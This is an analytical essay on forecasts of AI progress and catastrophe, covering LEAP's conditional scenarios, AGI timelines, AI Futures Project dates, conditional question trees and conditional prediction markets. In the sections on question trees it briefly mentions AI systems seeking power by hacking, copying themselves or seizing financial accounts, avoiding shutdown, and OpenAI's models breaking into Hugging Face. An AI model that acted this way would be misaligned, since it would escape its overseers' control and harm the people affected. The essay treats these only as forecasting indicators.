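A risk of 0.08% is one in 1,250, and there is little reason to trust anyone to distinguish it from one in 500. The way a question is asked can change such figures enormously, as it did with FRI's earlier question about extinction. Forecasters can't learn much from experience either. If there is no catastrophe by 2030 and FRI scores forecasts by squared error, with a penalty of 1 for being certain and wrong, the penalty is 0.000009 for a forecast of 0.3% and 0.0000006 for a forecast of 0.08%, a difference too small for either forecaster to notice.

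AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such figures don't come from a validated model or method, and that policymakers should not treat them like other forecasts. The objection doesn't extend to all forecasting, since one of the paper's two writers, Arvind Narayanan, advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. It is a strong reason not to treat 0.08% as a measurement, but a weaker reason to doubt that rapid progress is more dangerous than slow progress, which forecasters agree on even when they disagree enormously about the level of risk.

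Superforecasters' answers have changed little since 2022. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* explains that FRI's 2022 tournament used nearly the same definition of catastrophe. Superforecasters in that tournament put the risk from AI by 2100 at 2.1%, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Their 2026 estimate was 2.4%. AI improved a lot in those four years, so they may have already expected the improvement, or their answers may hardly respond to evidence.

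A median can also hide a deep split. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 22-person project in which the group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. If eleven people each held one of these two views and six were skeptics, the median would be 0.12%. If one skeptic then switched to the other view, the median would jump to 20%, while the average would rise only from 9% to 11%. LEAP's experts are probably less divided, but Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in forecasts across LEAP's early questions.

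Definitions can make an even larger difference. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm within five years, based on a study that surveyed 272 experts. LEAP's median expert gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% chance. The study's own page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, sets the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or an intangible harm such as the collapse of privacy, so an event could qualify with less than a hundredth of the deaths that LEAP requires. MIT's figures are also averages rather than medians, and they are conditional on "business as usual", in which nobody adds new protections against AI's risks.

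One way to make tiny probabilities more reliable is to ask about smaller disasters as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which FRI launched in September 2026 and which uses language models to forecast catastrophic risks. Harford reports that AIRO gives an AI catastrophe on LEAP's scale a chance of less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. It also forecasts losses as small as a thousand lives, and he points out that people can observe these and might learn from them about larger risks. That would help if small and large disasters had similar causes, but a good record of forecasting fraud and accidents would be weak evidence that the models can forecast AI turning against people. The models may also have read LEAP's results, so their agreement with the experts isn't independent evidence.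 They can't yet replace the panel for comparing scenarios. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier.

### Cybercrime losses

The FBI publishes the answer to LEAP's cybercrime question every year. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The table shows the median expert's forecasts of reported losses.

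| Year | Slow | Rapid | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

Experts also give a one-in-four chance that losses in 2031 will be at least $93 billion under rapid progress. Many respondents expected AI to help criminals deceive people, for example with deepfakes and personalized messages.

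The cybercrime forecasts are lower than they look, because even the forecast for rapid progress implies slower growth in losses than in recent years. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts for 2031 imply growth of about 14% a year under slow progress and 22% under rapid progress. If the 27% rate continued, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast for rapid progress. Three years is a short record, and growth may slow for other reasons, but one might expect experts who think AI favors attackers to forecast at least the recent trend.

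The $6 billion gap for 2026 is odd, because nothing AI does in 2029 can affect fraud in 2026, and the year was almost half over when the survey closed. A world heading for rapid progress could already be moving faster in 2026, but $6 billion is a large difference to come from that alone. Some respondents may have raised all their answers when they read the word "rapid".

The FBI usually publishes its figures the following spring, so the result for 2026 should arrive more than three years before anyone judges which scenario applies. The 2031 result will test at most one of the two forecasts for that year, and neither if progress is moderate. The statistic is also an imperfect measure of crime, because it rises when more victims report their losses. But a forecaster who is badly wrong about 2026 can find out and revise her forecast for 2028, which nobody can do for a catastrophe.

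### Counting authoritarian states

LEAP participants also forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will rate as authoritarian in 2040. Only China and Russia are rated authoritarian now. With no scenario assumed, the median expert and superforecaster expect the number to stay about the same. Under rapid progress, FRI reports, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more.

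These results compare a middle estimate with an upper one, so they don't establish that rapid AI progress threatens democracy. Someone who thinks two is the most likely number can also give four or more a 25% chance, so the median expert might hold both views without thinking that AI progress makes any difference. Measuring the effect of rapid progress would require the chance of four or more with no scenario assumed, or under slow progress.

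The 25% may be too low. FRI probably asked for percentiles, as it did for other questions, and a 75th percentile of four would produce this figure. The chance of exceeding the 75th percentile is 25% for a continuous quantity like growth, but a count can be exactly four, which adds to the chance of four or more. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance of two authoritarian states, 20% of three, 28% of four and 7% of five. Her 75th percentile is four and her 95th is five, but her chance of four or more is 35%.

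FRI describes the increase as two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies "backsliding into authoritarianism". If the question counts the ten economies that are largest in 2040, the number could also change without any country changing its system of government. Russia could drop out of the top ten, or a growing authoritarian economy could enter it.

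## Dates that assume AGI arrives or that nothing slows it

The scenario forecasts describe what would follow if AI progressed at a given pace. Other forecasts give dates for the progress itself, and many of those dates also depend on a condition.

In LEAP's eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

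To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor. A footnote in FRI's post gives a different standard, beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote is probably a loose paraphrase, but taken literally it sets a much higher bar than the 90th percentile.

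### What 2050 means without the condition

The year 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. A person who gave the median expert's answers can remove the condition by multiplying:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050 given AGI before 2100) = 80% × 50% = 40%

The same step converts her other answers:

| AGI by | Chance if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
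| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Her unconditional median is the year when the overall chance reaches 50%. The conditional chance must then be 62.5% (50% ÷ 80%), which is halfway between her answers for 2050 and 2065. If her probability rises evenly between those years, her median is 2057 or 2058. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AGI won't arrive this century, so she has no 90th-percentile date this century.

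The lower the chance of AGI given in the first answer, the larger the correction. Someone who gave AGI a 95% chance and the same conditional dates would have an unconditional median of about 2052. With a 60% chance, it would fall after 2065. With a chance below 50%, there would be no unconditional median before 2100, though the conditional median would still be 2050.

For the whole panel, 40% is only an approximation, because the product of two medians may not match what the median forecaster believes. The same is true of their difference or ratio. FRI could get the exact figure by multiplying each respondent's two answers and then taking the median.

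These dates also depend on when a majority of the panel agrees that the capability exists. A forecaster who expects the capability in 2045, and thinks the panel will need three years to agree, should answer 2048. A system that a company keeps private doesn't count. FRI did ask here for the probability of a majority, not for a share of the votes.

FRI also asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, but its post on the wave doesn't report the answers. An earlier result suggests they could differ a lot from the AGI dates. In February 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance of rapid progress by the end of 2030, while the May answers imply the same chance of AGI by 2039. Taken literally, the rapid scenario should be harder to reach than AGI, since it includes robots that do plumbing and FRI's definition of AGI doesn't require a body. The best-match rule probably explains much of the gap,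 because a panel could call progress rapid while AI still lagged behind good professionals in many occupations.

The experts' dates may be too late. In the same wave, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. When the survey opened, the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate were 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Getting from there to eight hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, or less than a year even at the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025. But the AGI question covers every office job, and the last few occupations could take decades longer to automate than software engineering.

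### Even odds by 2035

LEAP's ninth wave also paired a probability with a date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050, a far lower bar than the catastrophes in the previous section. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, would happen by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031.

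"Even odds by 2035" therefore means a chance of about 31% based on the experts' answers (62% × 50%) and 35% based on the superforecasters'. The chances by 2031 are about 16% and 18%.

The multiplication works only if both answers cover the same period. FRI describes the dates as conditional on an event "occurring", without repeating the 2050 deadline. If respondents took this to mean "ever occurring", the first factor should be the chance that such an event ever happens, which is at least 62% and could be close to 100%. The chance by 2035 would then be between 31% and 50%. Most respondents probably carried the deadline over from the previous question, so 31% is the better estimate.

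A deadline also makes conditional dates look early. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at a constant 4% a year from the middle of 2026. Her chance of an event is then about 32% by the end of 2035 and 63% by the end of 2050, so if an event occurs before the 2050 deadline, the chance that it occurs by the end of 2035 is almost exactly 50%. Her figures nearly match the experts', but she doesn't expect the 2030s to be any more dangerous than the 2040s, and her unconditional chance reaches 50% only in 2043. The experts' figure for 2031 is lower than the 20% that a constant risk would give, so they may expect the danger to grow over the next few years, but their answers don't suggest a sharp peak around 2035.

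### As fast as technically feasible

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a different kind of condition. Its forecasts leave open whether a milestone will arrive but assume that nobody holds AI back. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They published these dates on August 16:

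| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Even if nobody slows AI down, Lifland thinks there is a one in ten chance that the automated coder won't arrive before late 2070, so the condition does little to narrow the range of dates.

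Kokotajlo and his colleagues prefer a method that starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that it reaches 20 with an automated coder, and that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The group's full model gives Kokotajlo an earlier date, partly because its doubling time shortens as AI automates more of the coding.

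The AI Futures Project adopted its condition only in August. It explains in an appendix that its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming the opposite. The group decided that a date for the fastest feasible progress would be more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. That is reasonable for people whose expertise is in the technology, but it makes their earlier dates hard to use. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Readers can't tell how much of the later change came from new evidence and how much, if any, came from the clarified condition.

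Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their dates again on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

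Their main reason was METR's report that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution amounts to a 1.7-fold speedup. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. They therefore kept only the simulated futures in which it happened, and the median date for the superhuman researcher in those futures is February 2027. When they also required the speedup in May to be only 1.2-fold, the date moved later.

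This also assumes that METR's estimate is about right, though METR would not be surprised by a true pace as low as 1.3 times the old one. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that six weeks before METR's report, an Anthropic system card had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold, so people who had followed Anthropic's figures had less reason to change their dates.

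### What the pauses changed

Some companies did hold back AI training or releases in 2026. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, it paused training of its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

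Read literally, the condition "as fast as technically feasible" had probably failed before the August forecasts came out, though the departure from it was small. In Kokotajlo's simple calculation, stopping all progress for two weeks would delay the automated coder from May 2028 to later that month or early June, while changing the doubling time from five months to six would delay it by more than four months. The August pause covered only part of one company's training, and the milestone depends on whichever company leads. September's pause had no fixed end, so it could delay the milestone more if it lasted and OpenAI would otherwise have been first.

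Uncertainty about the technology is much larger than any of this. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one parameter in the original AI Futures model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster over time. The August update added methods that depend less on it.

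Cancelling a model's release may delay some forecast dates but not others. A company can use an automated coder or a superhuman researcher internally without ever selling it, so a cancelled launch need not delay the date for either. FRI's definition of AGI requires commercial availability, so a company that withheld its best model could delay that date by years.

The November forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", a looser condition that a two-week pause doesn't break. A year-long halt across the industry clearly would, but Lifland and colleagues don't say how large a slowdown counts as substantial. If there are a few more pauses of two or three months and 2027 ends without a superhuman researcher, people could disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition wasn't met.

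### Allowing for a slowdown

Removing the condition that nothing slows AI down takes more information than removing LEAP's condition that AGI arrives before 2100. For LEAP's, the probability that AGI arrives before 2100 is enough, because if it doesn't, it can't have arrived by 2050 either. But if companies or governments slow AI down, the superhuman researcher may still arrive later. A reader therefore needs the probability of a slowdown and a second set of dates that assumes one, ideally a set for each length of slowdown.

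Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027 if nothing slows progress. She also thinks there is a 50% chance of a substantial slowdown, which would cut the chance of arrival by then to 10%. Her overall chance is 35% (50% × 60% + 50% × 10%), so her unconditional median is later than 2027.

Even this may be too high, because fast progress makes a slowdown more likely. Suppose the technology would allow a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 in 60% of possible worlds, and any slowdown would push it past that date. The chance of a slowdown is 70% in those fast worlds, where alarming incidents are common, and 20% in the rest. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 50%, but the superhuman researcher arrives by the end of 2027 in only 18% of worlds (60% × 30%). Ignoring the link between fast progress and slowdowns would give 30%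 (60% × 50%).

"If nothing slows it" can also mean two different things in the example. Among the worlds where nobody slows AI down, only 36% have a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 (18% ÷ 50%), because the absence of a slowdown is evidence that progress was less alarming. If someone could prevent every slowdown without changing anything else, the figure would be 60%. The AI Futures dates are closer to the second meaning, since they come mainly from models of how fast the technology could advance.

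Few published forecasts supply the missing probabilities. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update asked for a companion forecast of policy and of slowdowns by the companies themselves. The closest question in LEAP is about governments restricting a model's initial release. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. But a company can keep training a model it isn't allowed to release. The question also excludes restrictions imposed after release, such as the US directive of June 12, 2026, which suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The August version of the AI Futures model could help with the dates, because it can now estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development.

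### Dates with no condition

In *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), Metaculus asks for an arrival date without assuming that the system will arrive or that nothing will slow it down. In August 2025 the median forecast was July 2032. Forecasters put only 1.4% probability on dates after 2199, the question's last year, so assuming arrival by then would hardly change the median. The forecasts should also allow for pauses, wars and regulation, in proportion to how likely each forecaster thinks they are.

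The definition has a large effect on the date. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets an easier standard, and its median in mid-2025 was May 2027, five years earlier than the median for the site's harder question, which had a similar number of forecasters. The harder question requires, among other things, that one system reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, according to the copy of its criteria in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because it includes robotics, but also too loose because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. It adds that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave a median chance of only 25% by 2048.

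| Forecast | Median date | Condition | What has to arrive | Who answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 2050 | It arrives before 2100 | Commercial AI that outperforms strong professionals in all non-physical occupations, by majority verdict | LEAP's experts |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | November 2027 to January 2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible | An AI that replaces the leading company's software engineers | Three forecasters, separately |
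| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | An AI that replaces human AI researchers | The update's authors |
| Metaculus, as quoted by a reader, September 2026 | February 2033 | None | A system that passes a long Turing test and other tests, including robotics | Volunteers on a public site |

LEAP's date is 17 years later than Metaculus's, which must be due to differences in the definitions and the people who answered. Assuming that AGI arrives can't explain the gap, because removing that assumption moves LEAP's date to about 2057 and widens the gap to about 24 years. Allowing for slowdowns moves the AI Futures Project's dates later, closer to Metaculus's. But the project would still be forecasting an AI that writes software or does research, which could exist for years before any system passed the robotics test.

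## Conditions that can be checked: question trees, platforms and markets

People could disagree about whether "rapid AI progress" or "no substantial deliberate slowdown" came true. Forecasters can avoid much of this disagreement by using a narrower condition with a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it was met. For example, one question is whether, by 2050, an AI system that cost more than $5 million will seek power, perhaps by hacking, copying itself or taking over financial accounts, so that AI developers have to try to disable or destroy it. There could still be borderline cases, but far fewer than with a description of the whole world in 2030.

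A narrow condition is also much less informative about the world. A finance ministry can prepare for "rapid AI progress", but it's hard to say what one disabled AI system would mean for employment. So someone has to work out which events are worth asking about.

### Growing a tree

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. FRI ran the study from May 2022 to October 2023, well before LEAP began. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

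Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. They then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by some date, often 2030, and would raise their estimate a lot. They chose one and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. In most interviews, they repeated this for two later dates, following one path of increasingly alarming signs. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event branches into "yes" and "no" and every path ends in a probability of extinction.

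Most of the interviewees' ideas were too vague to check, so FRI's staff turned them into 75 questions with detailed rules. One is about AI shutting people out of ordinary life by 2030. The answer is yes if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

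Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. FRI then chose 13 of the 75 questions, partly based on their answers, for a longer survey that asked people to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts also took the longer survey, but each answered only a few questions.

### Measuring how informative a question is

A question tells a forecaster little if she is almost sure of the answer, or if neither answer would change her mind. McCaslin and colleagues combined the two considerations in one number. Let U be extinction and c the indicator event:

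Informativeness = [P(c) × D(if yes) + P(not c) × D(if no)] ÷ H

D measures how far an answer moves the forecast. If p is the current probability of extinction and q is the probability after the answer, then:

D = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

H = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

H is the highest value the part in square brackets can take, which it would reach if knowing the question's answer made it certain whether extinction was coming. A question that scores 10% is a tenth as informative as one that would give this certainty.

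One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, the chance of a yes to the question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life at 0.5%, and the chance of extinction if the answer was yes at 10%. By the law of total probability, these imply a chance of extinction of about 0.05% if the answer was no ((0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) ÷ 99.5%), so the researchers didn't need to ask for it.

| Answer | Probability | New risk of extinction | D | Probability × D |
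| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.5% | 10% | 0.367 | 0.00183 |
| No | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Total | | | | 0.00198 |

When p is 0.1%, H is 0.00791, so the question's informativeness is 25%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of a yes answer, which the forecaster gives a one-in-200 chance.

### What the trees found

This was the superforecasters' most informative question for 2030, with an average of 3.6%, but only because of that one person. Without them, the average would have been about 0.5%. The other seven thought a yes was much more likely than that person did, but that it would hardly change their estimates. The study also reports that a yes would multiply the risk by 13 on average, but one person answered 100 and the other seven answers average about 1.

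Questions from the trees for 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions on forecasting sites (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the interviews, because FRI had filtered its own 75 questions using the same superforecasters, while it picked most of the sites' questions for their popularity. The filter didn't work very well, but it may still explain some of the advantage. Among the experts, a popular question about whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040 came third out of thirteen.

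Questions with distant deadlines were also much more informative to the experts. Those for 2050 and 2070 averaged 5.9%, compared with 0.6% for 2030. The most informative, at about 15%, was whether in 2070 the world will still lack an AGI that performs well on tests of alignment (whether an AI does what people intend), but the answer will come too late for most of the experts to use.

Narrow yes-or-no questions have one clear advantage over the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, which is that no panel has to choose the best match. Exactly one combination of answers must come true, so the formula for combining scenarios applies. Seven superforecasters considered all sixteen combinations of answers to four such questions, giving the probability of each and the risk of extinction if it happened. Their average estimate of the risk was 0.94%. It would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened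 and 0.3 times as high if none did. The work grows quickly with the number of questions, since ten would have 1,024 combinations.

### Why indicators don't settle the argument

FRI used similar methods in the 22-person project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, a group concerned about AI risk and a group of skeptics looked for questions, mostly about events by 2030, that might bring them closer together. The median skeptic worked on this for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but the concerned group's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen only from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' estimate had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

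One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry skeptics who distrust theoretical arguments, and a no would reassure the concerned group. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

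A large reduction would have been surprising. A coherent forecaster can't expect new evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction, because her current estimate is already the average of the estimates she might end up with. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20% and a skeptic at 0.2%, and both give an indicator a 50% chance of occurring. Their estimates would rise to 26% and 0.3% if it occurred and fall to 14% and 0.1% if it didn't. The gap would be 25.7 or 13.9 points, which averages 19.8, the same as now.

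If the concerned person's estimate stays higher than the skeptic's whatever the answer, an indicator can narrow the expected gap only when the two disagree about how likely each answer is. If the concerned person expects a yes and the skeptic expects a no, one of them will be surprised and move toward the other. Even so, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that she will ever put it at 1% or higher.

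The two groups also disagree mostly about what happens long after 2030. Both thought AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Near-term economic effects weren't strong indicators for either group, so the growth figures for 2030 may do little to settle the argument about catastrophe, even if they settle the economists' argument.

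*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another way to use a tree, in which one person assigns their own probabilities to another person's chain of events. This can show which step the two disagree about, even if no single answer would make them agree.

Although both studies are a few years old, most questions in the disagreement study don't resolve until 2030, and the leading questions from the trees have deadlines between 2030 and 2070. Some could resolve yes before their deadlines. For example, the question about power-seeking AI lists hacking as one of the relevant behaviors, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026. But a yes also requires the developers to try to disable or destroy the system, so a judge would have to decide whether halting a test was enough.

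### A workshop on AI policy

Forecasters can also start from scenarios to find narrow questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of questions whose answers give early signs of which scenario is coming.

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, did something similar at a two-day workshop in spring 2023, where they wrote four scenarios for 2030. In "The Pause Perdures", society stops AI from advancing much beyond GPT-4. In "Gatekeeper", an international organization controls the only superintelligent system. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people hand more and more decisions to AI until the human population is falling. In "Crash on Takeoff", humanity is extinct by 2030.

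About 20 experts and professional forecasters took part. The experts first identified developments that would push the world toward each scenario, and the organizers wrote questions about those developments and possible policies. The forecasts therefore depend on single events rather than whole scenarios. On average only five or six people answered each question, and the organizers warned that the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience" and shouldn't be treated as fully authoritative. These are three of the median conditional forecasts:

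| Outcome | Condition | If it happens | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US limits computing power for AI training by 2025 | A "moderate AI catastrophe" happens first | 30% | 10% |
| AI agents improve their own software | Restrictions on how programs can call AI models | 67% | 90% |
| AI agents improve their own software | Those restrictions and export controls on AI models | 60% | 90% |

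The first outcome didn't happen, so 10% was closer than 30%. But only one of the two forecasts should count, and which one depends on whether there was a moderate catastrophe. The workshop defined this as a disaster that prompts a public statement of concern from a senior official in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, so which forecast counts depends partly on how readily officials make such statements.

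Metaculus concluded from the second pair that restrictions on calling AI models could have a high impact. The workshop's other figures suggest that most of the benefit comes from export controls. Participants gave the restrictions a 7% chance of being in place by 2027, and the restrictions and export controls together a 5% chance. This means that five out of every seven worlds with the restrictions also have export controls. If the risk in those five is 60% and the average over all seven is 67%, the risk in the other two must be about 85%. The restrictions on their own would then be associated with a fall in risk of only about five points, rather than 23. These figures are medians from a handful of people, so they are too rough for a precise calculation and are also weak support for the conclusion about restrictions.

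### Questions that may never count

Metaculus' conditional pairs let users link one question to the outcome of another (*Introducing Conditional Pairs*, 2023). In Metaculus' example, users forecast whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, will decline, first assuming that Bing has at least 5% of the search market in March 2024 and then assuming that it doesn't. Users can also make conditional forecasts of numbers and dates.

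A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Otherwise, it is usually annulled. A forecaster still does best by giving her honest conditional probability if her forecast can't affect the condition, since it won't affect her score when the condition fails, but she has less reason to work hard on it.

Suppose a site pays $500 minus $500 times the squared error. Without doing any research, a forecaster would answer 50%. With an hour of research, she would learn that the right answer is 30%. Changing her answer cuts her expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.21 and earns her an extra $20 on average. If the site scores her forecast only when a condition comes true, and that condition has a 10% chance, her hour earns an extra $2 on average. The site could restore the incentive by paying ten times as much whenever the condition comes true, but then forecasters' earnings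 would depend much more on luck.

Annulment also makes it harder to learn who is good at conditional forecasting. Out of 200 questions with independent conditions that each have a 10% chance, about 20 will be scored. If a forecaster gives 30% every time, and that is the correct probability, the share of events that happen will typically differ from 30% by about three percentage points if all 200 questions are scored, and by about ten if only 20 are. The problem is worse if the questions share a condition. If all 200 assume rapid AI progress, and that has a 10% chance, there is a 90% chance that none of them will be scored.

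Another problem is that a forecast can influence the decision it depends on. Someone who wants to stop a law can predict disaster if it passes. If the prediction helps defeat the law, the site annuls the prediction, so it doesn't affect her record.

Some conditional forecasts are hard to score even if the condition comes true. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction by 2100 conditional on each of four indicators from FRI's study. People will be able to check the indicators, but if AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to their forecasters as the indicators resolve, starting in 2030, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would. That would be a useful test of whether people can predict how they will revise their estimates, but not of whether their estimates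 of the risk are accurate.

### Betting on a condition

In a conditional prediction market, people bet on an outcome and get their money back if the condition isn't met. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, dynomight (2025) gives the example of a contract that costs $0.12. If the condition is met, the buyer gets $1 if the outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders should buy if they think the conditional probability is above 12% and sell if they think it is lower, so the price should settle near their estimate of that probability.

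The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions, a system he calls futarchy. Voters or their representatives would choose a measure of success, and the government would adopt a policy if traders expected a better result with it than without it. This requires the prices to show what the policy would cause, which conditional probabilities don't always do.

For example, suppose there is a market on whether AI will cause a deadly accident, conditional on a new licensing law passing. There is a 30% chance that alarming evidence about AI will emerge before the vote. The law would cut the risk of an accident by a quarter either way, but legislators are much more likely to pass it if the evidence emerges.

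| Evidence | Probability | Chance the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarming | 30% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Reassuring | 70% | 10% | 6% | 8% |

The law passes in 31% of cases, and the evidence is alarming in more than three quarters of those. A contract that pays out if there is an accident should therefore cost about 25 cents conditional on the law and 11 cents conditional on no law. A government that followed these prices would reject a law that makes everyone safer, even though the traders made no mistake. The risk of an accident would be about 13% if the government passed the law regardless of the evidence, and 18% if it never passed it.

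This objection is older than the 2025 debate. dynomight made it in 2022 and later found that other bloggers had made essentially the same point in 2015, 2017 and 2021. The 2015 version, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, uses the example of a presidential election and a nuclear attack.

Hanson (2025), in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replies that making the bets conditional on random decisions solves the problem. A legislature could announce that there is a 1% chance it will decide by flipping a coin, and that it will cancel all bets unless it does. The coin is as likely to choose the law when the evidence is alarming as when it is reassuring, so the prices would be about 13 and 18 cents. The legislature could then use these prices to decide in the other 99% of cases.

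This works in theory, but it makes annulment much more common. Each contract would have only a 1 in 200 chance of counting, so traders would have little reason to study the law carefully. Legislators would also have to obey the coin, even if that meant rejecting a law they believed would save lives. A company could do this for many small decisions, but a parliament seems unlikely to do it for AI regulation.

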